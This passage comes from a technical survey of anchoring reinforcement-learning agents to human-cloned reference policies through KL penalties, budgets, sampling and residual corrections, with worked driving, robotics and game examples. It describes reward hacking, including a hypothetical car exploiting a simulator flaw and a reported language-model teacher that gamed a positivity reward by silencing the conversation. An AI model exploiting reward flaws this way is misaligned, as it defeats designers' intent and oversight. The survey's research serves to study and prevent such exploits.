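Suppose the agent's mean is 0.2 away from the clone's and the agent's spread is 0.1. If the clone's spread is also 0.1, the divergence is 2. If the clone's spread is 0.01, the divergence is about 247. The pull on an action a toward the clone is proportional to (a − μ_τ)/σ_τ², so it grows a hundredfold when the clone's spread shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. The resulting gradients, which adjust the agent's parameters, outweigh the reward and push the agent to imitate the clone most closely where the clone is least reliable.

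To confirm that the variance was responsible, the team took a reference policy whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best performance and lowered only its variance, from 0.01 to 0.005 and then 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and gradients exploded, and the agent's returns stagnated or collapsed. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Several obvious fixes failed. A lower limit on the variance keeps the penalty finite but still ties the agent to poor mean actions, and the cloned policies in the main experiments already had a limit of about 0.01. Rewarding the clone for randomness during fitting raised the variance in isolated patches, but the variance was still higher near the data than away from it. Penalizing large network weights also failed. Ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, still had collapsed variance in some regions. A heavier-tailed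 distribution made the pull grow with 1/σ instead of 1/σ², but agents anchored to it learned nothing useful on the two hand tasks.

The remedy that worked was a Gaussian process, a model that makes predictions by comparing a new situation with every recorded one. A function k measures the similarity between two situations. Writing D for the recorded situations, the model's variance in a new situation s is

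k(s, s) − k(s, D) · k(D, D)⁻¹ · k(D, s).

The first term is the uncertainty before seeing any data, and the second is how much the data reduce it. Far from every demonstration, k(s, D) approaches zero, so the uncertainty returns to its full value. The penalty is therefore strict near the demonstrations and mild elsewhere, which leaves the agent free to explore there.

Rudner and colleagues first tested this on three simulated walking and running bodies, using 15 demonstrations for each from an already trained agent. Their method outperformed every alternative on all three, including one that used the same learning algorithm with an ordinary cloned network. They then tested it on a simulated five-fingered hand, with 25 demonstrations per task and a reward only for finishing. On the door task, the agent reached 90% success within 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the previous leading method,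 needed four times as many. On a pen-turning task, their method matched or beat the others.

To test whether better mean actions explained these results, an experiment compared reference policies that had the same means and differed only in how they estimated uncertainty. On the door task, agents anchored to the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100% success. With neural-network estimates of the variance, success peaked at no more than 20% and later declined. This is the clearest evidence that a reference policy must express uncertainty where demonstrations are lacking. Such a policy can also need less data. On one of the running tasks, a single demonstration worked as well as 15.

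Training time grows with the number of recorded decisions. A round of training took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 decisions, and 47 seconds with 15,000. At that rate, half an hour of driving would be manageable, but the 70,000 hours of Minecraft video would not. The team leaves control from camera images to future work.

Discrete actions can prevent an overconfident clone from making the gradients explode. When a network scores each action in a list and the penalty is the forward KL, as in both driving papers with Cornelisse as first author, the gradient with respect to each score is π(a) − τ(a), which never exceeds 1 in size. But the clone still pulls the agent steadily toward the wrong action.

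### When the clone is too open-minded

Even when the clone is sensibly uncertain about what people would do, an agent kept close to it can stray from human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that the agent can be close to the clone in KL divergence, and people close to the clone, without the agent being close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action, the clone gives it a 1% probability, and the agent copies the clone exactly. The divergence from people to the clone, which maximum likelihood keeps small, is 0.01, and the divergence from the agent to the clone, which the penalty keeps small, is zero. The divergence from the agent to people is still infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that people never take.

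Cohen and colleagues argue that in new situations more data cannot eliminate that stray 1%, even for an ideal imitator. Their ideal imitator assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator, starting with higher weights for simpler hypotheses, and adjusts the weights by how well each hypothesis fits the data. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

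If nobody in the recordings ever drove in snow, two very different hypotheses can fit the recordings perfectly. One is that these drivers would carry on much as usual in snow. The other is that they drive normally until the first snowfall and from then on do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Although the second sounds absurd, the data can never change the relative weight of the two, which depends only on how much longer a computer program for the second would have to be. If that program needs 100 extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the first, however many hours of driving the imitator has seen.

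That number is tiny, but the penalty depends on its logarithm. An agent that waits for snow and then maximizes reward incurs a total divergence of at most 100 bits, or about 69 nats, the unit used so far. Ten one-in-a-thousand actions would incur about the same penalty. The agent incurs it only once, because as soon as its behavior begins to match the strange hypothesis, the imitator gives that hypothesis more weight and predicts more of the same behavior, so continuing adds almost no divergence. Additional data help only by making simple, unprecedented events rarer, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

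They don't conclude that another measure of distance would be better. If designers limit the total variation distance (roughly, the amount of probability that the agent moves between actions), the agent moves as much probability as the limit allows to the reward-maximizing actions, however unlikely people are to take them. This happens even when the reference policy copies people perfectly. A KL penalty at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

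In one experiment, the team had an agent play a teacher in written conversations. A language model, Mixtral, served as both the reference policy and the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. A fixed λ was hard to tune because it either failed to stop a high-reward strategy or kept the agent from learning at all. The team instead gave the agent a fixed budget of KL divergence for each conversation. With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of the budget to establish the silence in the first few turns, after which staying silent added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10, the agent only partly succeeded in silencing the conversation, but an automated judge still preferred the unmodified model's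 teaching about 85% of the time.

A divergence of 10 corresponds to behavior that the reference policy would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. The team doubts that real teachers are silent even that often. If they are not, the agent was further from people than from the model of people. When the team made the conversations longer under the same total budget, empty replies were at least as frequent, so a low average penalty per step is poor evidence that an agent is behaving normally.

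Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns an imitator that no computer can run. Their experiment confirms that an agent can, with little penalty, steer a reference model into simple behavior that people would not show, but it does not confirm that reward-maximizing strategies are themselves simple. It also covers only one task, with a handful of training runs. The argument does not directly apply to driving, because it needs an imitator that remembers the agent's past behavior and updates on it, whereas the clones of Cornelisse and colleagues predict from the current observation alone. Something similar could still happen, because the agent's actions change what the clone observes. Once a car has crossed into the wrong lane, the clone's most likely action may be to keep going straight.

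Their proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, one hypothesis about the driver at the red light might be that people wait 90% of the time, take the side street 9.9% and dodge the line 0.1%, while another puts these figures at 80%, 20% and 0%. The pessimistic probabilities are then 80%, 9.9% and 0%, which add up to 89.9%. In the remaining 10.1% of cases, the imitator asks a human what to do.

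If the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the pessimistic imitator gives no action more probability than people do. An agent that is close to the imitator is then at least as close to people, and it can never do something that people never do. The requests for help become rarer over time, but a car in moving traffic can't always wait for an answer. Nobody has a practical way to compute this imitator, either. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might approximate it but are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic.

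The two remedies conflict. Rudner and colleagues want the reference policy to permit almost any action in unfamiliar situations, because they use it to help an agent find rewards that the designer wants it to find. A designer who fears exploits has reason to want the opposite. A flaw in the simulator may well lie in a situation that no demonstrator reached, and if the reference policy is highly uncertain there, as the lack of data warrants, there is no penalty to keep the agent from exploiting the flaw.

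### How much exploration demonstrations can save

When the reward is sound, we can prove how much a fitted reference policy helps. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) considers an agent that clones N demonstrations, then explores under a reverse KL penalty until it finds a policy whose reward is within ε of the best achievable.

The proof begins with a policy cloned from N expert demonstrations. In a task with S situations, A actions and H steps per episode, the divergence KL(expert‖clone), summed over an episode, is at most on the order of SAH/N, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as many demonstrations therefore cut the bound to about a tenth.

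The next step limits the harm that the penalty can do. The expert's own policy is one that the agent could adopt, and it would incur a penalty of λ · KL(expert‖clone). If training finds a policy whose reward minus penalty is within r of the best possible, that policy scores at least as well as the expert would, less r. Leaving out its own penalty can only raise the score. The agent's reward therefore falls short of the optimum by at most

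e + r + λ · KL(expert‖clone),

where e is the expert's own shortfall. A more accurate clone allows a larger λ for the same final error.

A larger λ in turn reduces exploration, because the agent has fewer policies worth trying. For the algorithm in the paper, the number of episodes needed is on the order of H⁵S²A/(λε). With λ set in proportion to Nε/(SAH), this becomes

H⁶S³A² / (Nε²).

Doubling the number of demonstrations, N, halves the bound. The known bounds for learning without demonstrations also grow as 1/ε² but are not divided by N. Their other factors differ, so the new bound may need a great many demonstrations to be smaller.

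The result holds for tasks with a finite list of situations, and a similar one holds for "linear" tasks, in which a known set of d features determines rewards and transitions. Neither kind of task includes driving from camera images. The expert has to be within ε/2 of optimal, and the agent uses a specialized exploration method that seeks out uncertain actions, whereas most anchored agents use standard algorithms. The clone also has to give every action some minimum probability. In the finite case, it adds one to each action's count, so if the expert was in a situation n times and took an action m of those times, the clone gives that action a probability of (m + 1)/(n + A).

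In a situation that the expert never visited, this formula makes all actions equally likely. Cohen and colleagues warn about this open-mindedness, but it does no harm here because the theorem assumes that more reward is always better. If exploiting a loophole in the reward earns more than playing as intended, demonstrators who ignore the loophole are not close to optimal, and the guarantee does not apply.

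## Building the anchor into training or action choice

Once designers have a reference policy τ, they must decide where to use it. They can add a penalty to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) or to the reward. They can also leave the agent's training unchanged and use τ to propose actions, which the agent then ranks or corrects. Even with the same τ and λ, an agent may dodge the stop line half the time under one form of penalty and less than 1% of the time under another.

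### A penalty in the loss or in the reward

Cornelisse and colleagues put the penalty in the loss. They train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far one update can move the policy, and minimize

L_PPO + λ · KL(τ‖π),

where the KL term is an average over the situations that the agent visits. Each update therefore combines a step toward more reward with a step toward the clone. They keep λ at 0.075 throughout. Cornelisse and Vinitsky had earlier used (1 − λ) · L_PPO + λ · KL(τ‖π), which becomes pure imitation at λ = 1. Their setting of λ = 0.06 corresponds to about 0.064 in the other formula.

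When an agent picks from a short list of actions, the designer can compute the divergence exactly by summing over the list, as Cornelisse and Vinitsky did with their 651 combinations of acceleration and steering. A StarCraft agent has too many actions to sum over, about 10^26 at each step according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. But the network in their agent, AlphaStar, chooses an action in parts (what to do, with which units, where, and when to act next), so a designer can compute a divergence for each part and add them up.

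To put the penalty in the reward, the designer replaces the reward at each step with

r − λ · log( π(a)/τ(a) ).

The amount subtracted from the reward averages λ · KL(π‖τ) over the agent's own actions. Reinforcement learning then counts future penalties as reductions in future reward, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which it would later deviate from τ. A penalty in the loss affects only the choice the agent makes in each situation, so it doesn't teach the agent to avoid those situations. With reverse KL, the optimal policy is proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) in both cases, but Q includes future penalties only when the penalty is part of the reward.

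Suppose swerving into the oncoming lane is only mildly unusual, but the clone, once there, strongly predicts moving back. If the penalty is in the reward, the later penalties for staying in the wrong lane count against the first swerve, whereas a penalty in the loss only encourages the car to return. However, an agent that anticipates later penalties also has an incentive to seek out situations where deviating is penalized lightly. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment used up most of its divergence budget early to reach a point where staying silent added almost no further divergence.

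The online notes *kl estimators* warn that confusing the two placements causes bugs. For example, a programmer might sample an action from π, compute log(π(a)/τ(a)) and differentiate it as a loss. The log τ(a) term does not depend on the agent's parameters, and the gradient of log π(a) averages to zero over actions sampled from π. The penalty's gradient would therefore average to zero, even though the penalty would appear in the training logs.

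### Forward and reverse KL

Suppose an agent takes an action that people never take with probability p, and otherwise behaves exactly as they do. It has scaled every human action's probability by 1 − p, so the ratio τ(a)/π(a) is 1/(1 − p) for each of them. The forward KL is therefore

KL(τ‖π) = −ln(1 − p),

which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 2.30 at p = 0.9. The reverse KL is infinite for any p above zero. If people take the action one time in a million, an agent that always takes it has a reverse KL of ln 1,000,000, or 13.8.

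The opposite happens when an agent stops doing something people do. Suppose people slow down for a merging car 40% of the time and change lanes 60% of the time, and the agent always changes lanes. The reverse KL is −ln 0.6, or only 0.51, but the forward KL is infinite because the agent never slows down. Penalizing forward KL therefore keeps the agent from dropping options that people use, while reverse KL rules out actions that people never take.

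Forward KL can still suppress an exploit if λ is large enough. Let Δ be the extra reward from an action that people never take, and suppose everything people do earns the same. The agent then maximizes

p · Δ + λ · ln(1 − p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1 − λ/Δ when λ is smaller than Δ, and the best p is zero otherwise. An exploit worth Δ = 10 takes up half of the agent's behavior at λ = 5, a tenth at λ = 9 and none from λ = 10 upward. The result does not depend on how strange the exploit would look to people.

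More generally, the optimal policy under forward KL is

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (ν − r(a)),

where ν is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. (This assumes that τ gives every action some probability.) The table applies this formula to the invented red-light example, in which dodging the stop line earns 10 and waiting earns 0.

| λ | Waits, reverse KL | Dodges, reverse KL | Waits, forward KL | Dodges, forward KL |
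|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | under 0.001% | over 99.9% | 4.5% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 95.0% | 9.0% | 89.9% |
| 2 | 74.3% | 12.2% | 18.0% | 79.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 0.7% | 45.0% | 49.6% |
| 11 | 89.0% | 0.2% | 88.4% | 0.9% |

At λ = 5, reverse KL nearly eliminates the dodge, while forward KL leaves it at about 50%. At λ = 0.5, both agents exploit the flaw almost all the time, but forward KL keeps some probability on waiting, which could help if someone later fixed the simulator and resumed training.

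The two directions also differ in how well they recover a lost habit. The forward gradient on an action's score is π(a) − τ(a), as before, and the reverse gradient is

π(a) · [ log( π(a)/τ(a) ) − KL(π‖τ) ].

If people slow down 40% of the time and the agent's probability of doing so has fallen to 0.1%, the gradient of forward KL is about 0.4 in magnitude and that of reverse KL is about 0.0065. Reverse KL is slow to restore an action that the agent has almost stopped taking because its gradient is multiplied by π(a), the agent's probability of taking that action. For an exploit that the agent uses half the time and people use one time in a million, reverse KL has the stronger gradient, at about 3.5 compared with 0.5 for forward KL.

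Published systems use both forward and reverse KL. Cornelisse and Vinitsky use forward KL, as do Cornelisse and colleagues and the Minecraft and NetHack agents whose designers wanted to retain skills. *SPACeR* uses reverse KL for driving. AlphaStar's direction is less clear, because Vinyals and colleagues write only that they minimize the divergence "between the supervised and current policy". Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction of mini-AlphaStar*, built a small-scale version from that paper and its pseudocode. They apply the penalty to the agent's own games but do not specify the direction in their description either.

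Both papers by Cornelisse use the direction that is weaker against exploits, but they mainly address alien conventions. Many of these conventions begin as near ties in reward, and when rewards are equal, both directions return exactly the human probabilities. The gain from a single decision may also be small, since each decision covers only a tenth of a second. With λ = 0.075, the formula above removes an action that people never take if it gains less than 0.075, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. I would not expect the same setting to stop an exploit with a large immediate reward.

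### Rewarding likely actions

*SPACeR* also adds α · log τ(a) to the reward at every step, where α is a weight. This is easy to implement because the designer needs τ's probability only for the action taken, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the result. It resembles a reverse KL penalty, but leaves out an important part:

−KL(π‖τ) = average of log τ(a) + H(π).

Here the average is over the agent's actions, and H(π) is the entropy of its policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The log τ reward includes only the first term, so nothing encourages the agent to keep its behavior varied.

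In the merging example, slowing down and changing lanes have equal rewards. An agent that copies people exactly receives an average of 0.6 · ln 0.6 + 0.4 · ln 0.4, or −0.67. One that always changes lanes receives ln 0.6, or −0.51, which is higher because it never takes the less common action. In general, the best policy always takes the action with the highest r(a) + α · log τ(a), apart from ties. In the red-light example, the agent always dodges if α is below about 1.47 and always waits if α is above it. It never takes the side street, whatever the value of α.

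An entropy bonus fixes this only if its weight is about right. If the weight is η, the optimal policy is proportional to τ(a)^(α/η) · exp(r(a)/η). With η = α, this is the ordinary reverse-KL solution. If η is only a tenth of α, human odds of 60 to 40 become odds of about 58 to 1. *SPACeR* found that its likelihood reward alone reduced entropy, and it adds a reverse KL term to the loss. The agent and the reference model choose from the same list of 200 short movements so that this term can be computed exactly.

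A designer can also reward resemblance to human play over a longer stretch of behavior. In some games, AlphaStar received extra reward for following a build order, the sequence of buildings and units a player makes early on. Vinyals and colleagues drew the build order at random from human games and measured how many edits would turn the agent's sequence into the human one. Because the build order changed from game to game, this reward could encourage variety, whereas a fixed log τ reward favors the most common choice. Some robot systems instead take the reward from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish human motion from the agent's.

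### A loss on recorded situations

A designer can also continue behavior cloning during reinforcement learning, by minimizing

L_RL − c · average of log π(a | o),

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, c is a weight, and the average is over recorded pairs of an observation o and a human action a. Apart from a constant, the second term is a forward KL from people to the agent. It needs no reference policy, so errors in fitting τ can't affect it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same approach in InstructGPT, a language model whose developers kept training it on its earlier text data to repair losses in performance.

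The KL divergence has to be forward here. *Lecture 10* explains, for language models, that training on samples from data minimizes forward KL, while reinforcement learning on the model's own samples corresponds to reverse KL. Computing reverse KL requires knowing how likely people were to take the agent's action. A recording shows only what one person did, so the designer would still have to fit a τ to estimate that probability.

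The more important difference is that the cloning loss applies directly only to situations in the recordings. The recordings may contain many cars approaching red lights, and the loss encourages the agent to brake in those situations. They probably contain no car that is already halfway around a stop line in the oncoming lane, so the loss can affect the agent's behavior there only because one network handles both situations, and that influence may be weak. An agent could match every recording perfectly and still use an exploit in situations that nobody recorded.

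A penalty on visited situations would apply to the car in the oncoming lane, but it would rely on probabilities extrapolated by τ. The designer must therefore choose between a penalty that may be wrong in unfamiliar situations and a loss that doesn't apply there.

Recorded data has the advantage instead in situations that the agent no longer reaches, because only recorded data can cover them, as rehearsal did in Montezuma's Revenge. A designer can use both approaches but then has a second weight to tune.

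### Sampling candidates from the reference policy

All the methods so far change what the agent learns. In best-of-N sampling, the agent instead draws N candidate actions from τ, estimates the long-run value of each, and takes the one with the highest estimate. Only the value estimates have to be learned, because the actions come from τ.

An action can win only if it appears among the candidates. The chance that action a appears at least once is

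1 − (1 − τ(a))^N ≤ N · τ(a).

Best-of-N sampling raises an action's probability at most N-fold over the policy it samples from, however wrong the value estimates are. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap, so its bound on average harm also applies to best-of-N.

The two methods distribute probability differently below the cap. In the red-light example, best-of-10 dodges 1% of the time, like the quantilizer with q = 0.1. But it takes the side street only 64% of the time, instead of 99%, and waits the other 35%, because in 35% of cases all ten candidates are "wait". For a finely divided range of actions with no ties in value, the reverse KL of best-of-N is

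ln N − (N − 1)/N,

or 1.40 for N = 10, compared with ln 10, or 2.30, for the quantilizer. When several samples can be the same action, as in this example, the formula gives an upper limit.

The cap also limits legitimate improvement. A Go program that sampled ten moves from a model of human play would find a one-in-10,000 move at most 0.1% of the time, however good the move was. To find it more than half the time, the program would need about 7,000 samples, and it would then sample a one-in-10,000 exploit just as often.

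As with quantilizers, repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. The cap on a sequence of T decisions is N^T. With N = 10 and ten decisions a second, the cap for one second of driving is a factor of ten billion. Drawing N whole plans instead keeps the N-fold cap for each plan, but only if the car carries out the chosen plan to the end. If it replans every tenth of a second to react to traffic, the caps multiply again. The cap is also relative to τ, so if the clone overestimates how often people do something, the agent may do it more than N times as often as people do.

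Besides sampling, another way to use τ when choosing an action is to apply the KL-penalized formula while searching through future moves, as some game-playing agents do.

### Correcting the reference action

Robot designers often start with a controller that works reasonably well and train the agent to adjust it. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, describe this method, called residual reinforcement learning. With ψ(s) for the controller's action in situation s and δ(s) for the learned correction, the robot carries out

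a = ψ(s) + δ(s).

The controllers they discuss are hand-built, but a clone of human demonstrations can fill the same role. If the designer limits the correction to at most ε, the robot's action always stays within ε of the reference action, even before the robot has learned anything. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this at the start of training, when an untrained policy may try almost anything. Rana and colleagues therefore say that KL-regularized training gives limited safety guarantees while a robot explores.

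A limit on the size of a correction differs from a limit on probability because it allows small changes that no demonstrator made. For example, a robot may only need to push slightly harder than any demonstrator did to get a peg into a hole. But a small correction can't take a car from one sensible plan to another. If the reference policy passes an obstacle on the left and the right side is better, the actions in between lead into the obstacle. Rana and colleagues note that the earlier residual methods had demonstrated only small changes to the underlying controller. Small corrections can also accumulate. If they move the car 2 cm sideways every tenth of a second, it drifts 20 cm in a second unless the reference policy steers back.

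Their own method combines the controller's and the agent's proposals according to how certain each is. When both proposals are bell curves, it weights each mean by 1/σ², where σ is the spread. If the controller proposes a steering angle of 0 with a spread of 0.1, and the agent proposes 0.2 with a spread of 0.3, the combined angle is 0.02. If training reduces the agent's spread to 0.05, the combined angle becomes 0.16. The weighting protects a robot from an agent that has not yet learned what to do. It gives little protection against an exploit the agent has practiced, because the agent's spread will be small there.

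Some cloned policies generate an action from the state s and random noise w, so that a = g(s, w). A designer can freeze g and train an agent to choose w. The agent is then limited to actions the clone can generate, and it can switch between human plans, such as passing on the left or the right, by changing w. However, nothing limits how often it picks noise that leads to a rare action, so if the clone fails to stop at a stop line one time in a thousand, the agent can fail to stop every time.

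A KL penalty on the noise fixes this. Passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the divergence between them, so if the agent's noise stays within a given reverse KL of the original noise, its actions stay at least as close to τ. The designer also has to keep w within its usual range, because extreme values can make g produce movements unlike anything in the demonstrations.

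### Choosing among the forms

| Form | What it limits | When to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL on visited situations | Actions that τ finds improbable | The reward may contain exploits | The agent may drop less common human options |
| Forward KL on visited situations | The loss of actions that τ takes | Retaining skills, or settling near ties such as road conventions | An inhuman action survives if its gain exceeds λ |
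| log τ(a) added to the reward | Improbable actions, without protecting variety | One typical human behavior is enough | The agent favors the single most common action |
| Cloning loss on recorded situations | Departures from people where data exist | Protecting skills that the agent rarely reaches, or when τ is unreliable | No direct effect in unrecorded situations |
| Best of N samples from τ | Each action's probability, at N times τ's | Value estimates are untrustworthy and decisions are few | Rare improvements are as hard to reach as rare exploits, and the cap compounds |
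| Bounded correction to τ's action | The distance from τ's action | The reference nearly works and needs fine adjustment | The agent cannot switch to a different plan |
| Learned input noise for τ | The set of actions available | The clone can already generate the right behavior, but not reliably | A rare action can become common without a penalty on the noise |

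## Setting the strength and loosening it later

An anchor strong enough to keep an agent away from exploits also tends to hold it near its demonstrators' skill level. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018) found this limit in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using 30 tasks, including mazes and laser tag, scored so that human performance is 100. They trained a large network with a penalty for departing from its teacher, a smaller agent that had already learned the tasks and scored 39.7 on them. The large network leveled off at about 41 with a constant penalty but reached 51.9 without a teacher. Their teacher was a program, but a clone of human players would limit an agent in the same way.

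The formula for reverse KL shows when a single λ can let an improvement in and keep an exploit out. The agent takes action a more often than action b when

r(a) − r(b) > λ · ln( τ(b)/τ(a) ).

Dividing the gain in reward by the logarithm gives the break-even λ, below which the policy chooses action a more often than action b. In the invented red-light example, dodging the stop line earns 10 more than waiting, and people wait 900 times as often as they dodge, so the break-even λ is 10/ln 900, or 1.47. Taking the legal side street earns only 1 more than waiting and has a break-even λ of 0.45. As the designer lowers λ, the dodge therefore overtakes waiting long before the side street can. If the dodge earned only 2 more than waiting, its break-even λ would be 0.29. At a λ of 0.4, the car would then take the side street 53% of the time and still dodge 7% of the time.

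### Choosing λ with a sweep

The usual way to choose λ is to train separate agents at several strengths and compare them. Here is a sweep for the red-light example, calculated from the exact solution.

| λ | Average stated reward | KL from people | Side street | Dodges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.11 | 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.010 | 11.8% | 0.7% |
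| 2 | 1.36 | 0.49 | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| 1.5 | 4.29 | 2.23 | 10.3% | 41.8% |
| 1 | 9.51 | 6.36 | 1.2% | 95.0% |

The λ = 1 agent is the worst in the table but has the highest reward, so a designer who looked only at reward would pick it. Divergence is a warning sign here, because it rises sharply along with reward between λ = 2 and λ = 1. Such a jump usually means that the agent has switched to a different strategy. The new strategy could be brilliant, so the designer has to watch what the agent does before and after the jump.

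Low divergence doesn't prove good behavior either. At λ = 5 the average divergence is only 0.010, yet the agent dodges seven times as often as people do. In a real project, nobody can fill in the last column until someone has noticed the dodge. A sweep therefore needs a separate measure of human-likeness, such as a count of traffic violations or people's judgments when they compare recordings of the agent with recordings of drivers.

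Including one very large λ in the sweep helps check the code. An agent trained with that λ should behave almost exactly like the clone, and if it doesn't, the penalty probably has a bug. Designers also need to check the scale of the rewards before copying λ from another project, such as the 0.075 used for the self-play driving agents, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

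### Divergence budgets

A designer can instead decide how far the agent may stray and let training find λ. The problem becomes

maximize expected reward, subject to KL(π‖τ) ≤ ε,

where ε is the divergence budget. After each update, the training program adjusts λ by the rule

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (KL(π‖τ) − ε) ),

where η is a small step size. The penalty grows while the agent is over budget and shrinks while it is under. In this role λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for turning a constraint into a price.

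In *Behavior-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Credit Assignment for High-Performance Control*, Ju, Tauberschmidt and colleagues (2026) train simulated race drivers to resemble professionals. They set a minimum for a reward that measures this resemblance, and training adjusts the reward's weight, a multiplier, alongside the policy. They want the agent to stand in for a driver when engineers test changes to a car, so a fast lap that exploits the simulator is of little use. They consider the weight hard to tune by hand because the best value differs between environments and may change during training.

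A budget has an advantage over a fixed λ when the reward from an exploit is unknown. With a budget of 0.1 in the red-light example, λ settles at about 2.7 and the agent dodges 3.6% of the time. If the flaw gave a reward of 50 instead of 10, λ would rise to about 13.6 and the agent would still dodge only 3.8% of the time, whereas an agent with λ fixed at 2.7 would almost always dodge. However, the exploit uses up most of the budget, and the side street's share falls from 13.2% to 10.2%.

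Designers usually limit the agent's average departure from human behavior over many decisions, so the agent can stay close to that behavior on most decisions and depart sharply on a few. A dodge that the agent is certain to take adds 6.9 to the total, so an average limit of 0.1 per decision allows one every 69 decisions, or about every seven seconds of driving. The teaching agent that learned to stay silent used its allowance for a conversation in much the same way. To prevent this, the designer has to set a limit for each situation.

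### Limits that vary with the situation

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, set such limits for physical robot arms. A human operator records 20 demonstrations of a task and then takes over from time to time while the robot practices. The team fits a bell curve to the operator's actions in each situation and requires

distance between the agent's action and the mean human action ≤ κ · σ(s),

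where σ(s) is the spread of human actions in situation s and κ is a constant. When one of the tasks was to hang a decorative knot on a hook, operators picked up the knot in much the same way every time but fumbled differently at the small hook. The limit is therefore tight for the pick-up and loose at the hook, where the robot has more to learn from its own attempts.

A separate network outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each situation, raising it where the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it where the agent stays within it. This network learns at a hundredth of the speed of the others because the multiplier can otherwise grow out of control. In a cabinet-opening task, the average multiplier quickly rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3.

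The robot reached about 90% success on that task after 15 minutes of training, 10 to 20 minutes sooner than two other reinforcement learning methods. On the knot it reached 100% after an hour, while a robot trained only to imitate the operator fell to 40% as more clumsy interventions entered its data. When Zhao and colleagues moved the knot just before the robot grasped it, success dropped from 100% to 53%, with 15 trials in each condition. When they replaced the multiplier with a constant 0.5 in another task, closing a trash bin, the robot learned just as quickly at first and then got worse. Without any imitation term, it eventually did about as well as with the full method but took about 13 minutes longer.

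Because the width of each limit depends on how consistent people are, a large reward for an exploit can't widen it. But people can also be inconsistent in easy situations. When drivers can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, their actions have a large spread, and the mean of those actions points straight at the obstacle. Inside a wide limit, only the reward guides the agent, so nothing there discourages an exploit. The estimate of σ can also shrink too far as the human model keeps training, so the team updates that model only after every 50 new samples.

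### Loosening on a schedule

A simpler way to get past the demonstrators' ceiling is to start with a strong anchor and weaken it as training proceeds. Schmitt and colleagues did this with kickstarting, the penalty that later worked best in NetHack. At iteration k the student minimizes

L_RL + λ_k · H(π_T‖π),

where π_T is the teacher's policy and H is the cross-entropy, which differs from the forward KL only by an amount the student can't affect. Each agent in the table trained for ten billion frames, with a weight that fell in a straight line to zero.

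| Starting weight | Zero at 1 billion frames | Zero at 2 billion | Zero at 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4 | 60.8 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 60.5 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

An agent trained without a teacher scored 51.9. The best schedules for reducing the weight scored far higher, but two of the slower ones scored slightly lower. Schmitt and colleagues say it was not apparent in advance that the weight needed to be reduced quickly.

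They also automated the choice with population-based training, in which many agents train in parallel and the weaker ones copy the stronger ones' parameters and settings, with small random changes. This reached a score of 56.9 without a hand-made schedule, and the weight was close to zero after two billion frames. When they supplied a separate teacher for each task, the process soon dropped a teacher that had never learned its own laser-tag game. Performance can therefore be a good guide to which teachers to ignore, if the score measures what the designer wants.

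Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, used a decaying weight to train a simulated five-fingered hand. Their method, DAPG, clones 25 demonstrations and then adds a cloning term to each reinforcement learning update with the weight

0.1 · 0.95^k · (largest advantage in the current batch),

where the advantage of an action is how much better it does than the agent's average in that situation. The weight decays because the demonstrations should be at least as good as the agent's actions early on, but may hold the agent back once it has caught up. By iteration 52, the factor 0.95^k has fallen to 7%.

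The cloning term matters because the cloned policy alone could often pick up a hammer but seldom swing it near the nail. The hammering demonstrations become useful only once the agent has learned to hold the tool. DAPG reached 90% success at moving an object to a target after 52 iterations, equivalent to about six hours of robot time. Reinforcement learning without demonstrations never learned the task when rewarded only for finishing it, and took 880 iterations, or 98 hours, even with a carefully shaped reward.

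The agents without demonstrations also held the hammer oddly and twisted the wrist unnaturally to open a door. The DAPG agents moved more like people, although Rajeswaran and colleagues judged this from video rather than measuring it. They rewarded DAPG only for completing the task, so an ordinary grasp that worked earned about as much as a strange one. That may explain why the agents kept the human style after the anchor had mostly faded. A 2018 follow-up, *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to real robot hands. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes DAPG as widely adopted, though AWAC learned faster in a direct comparison.

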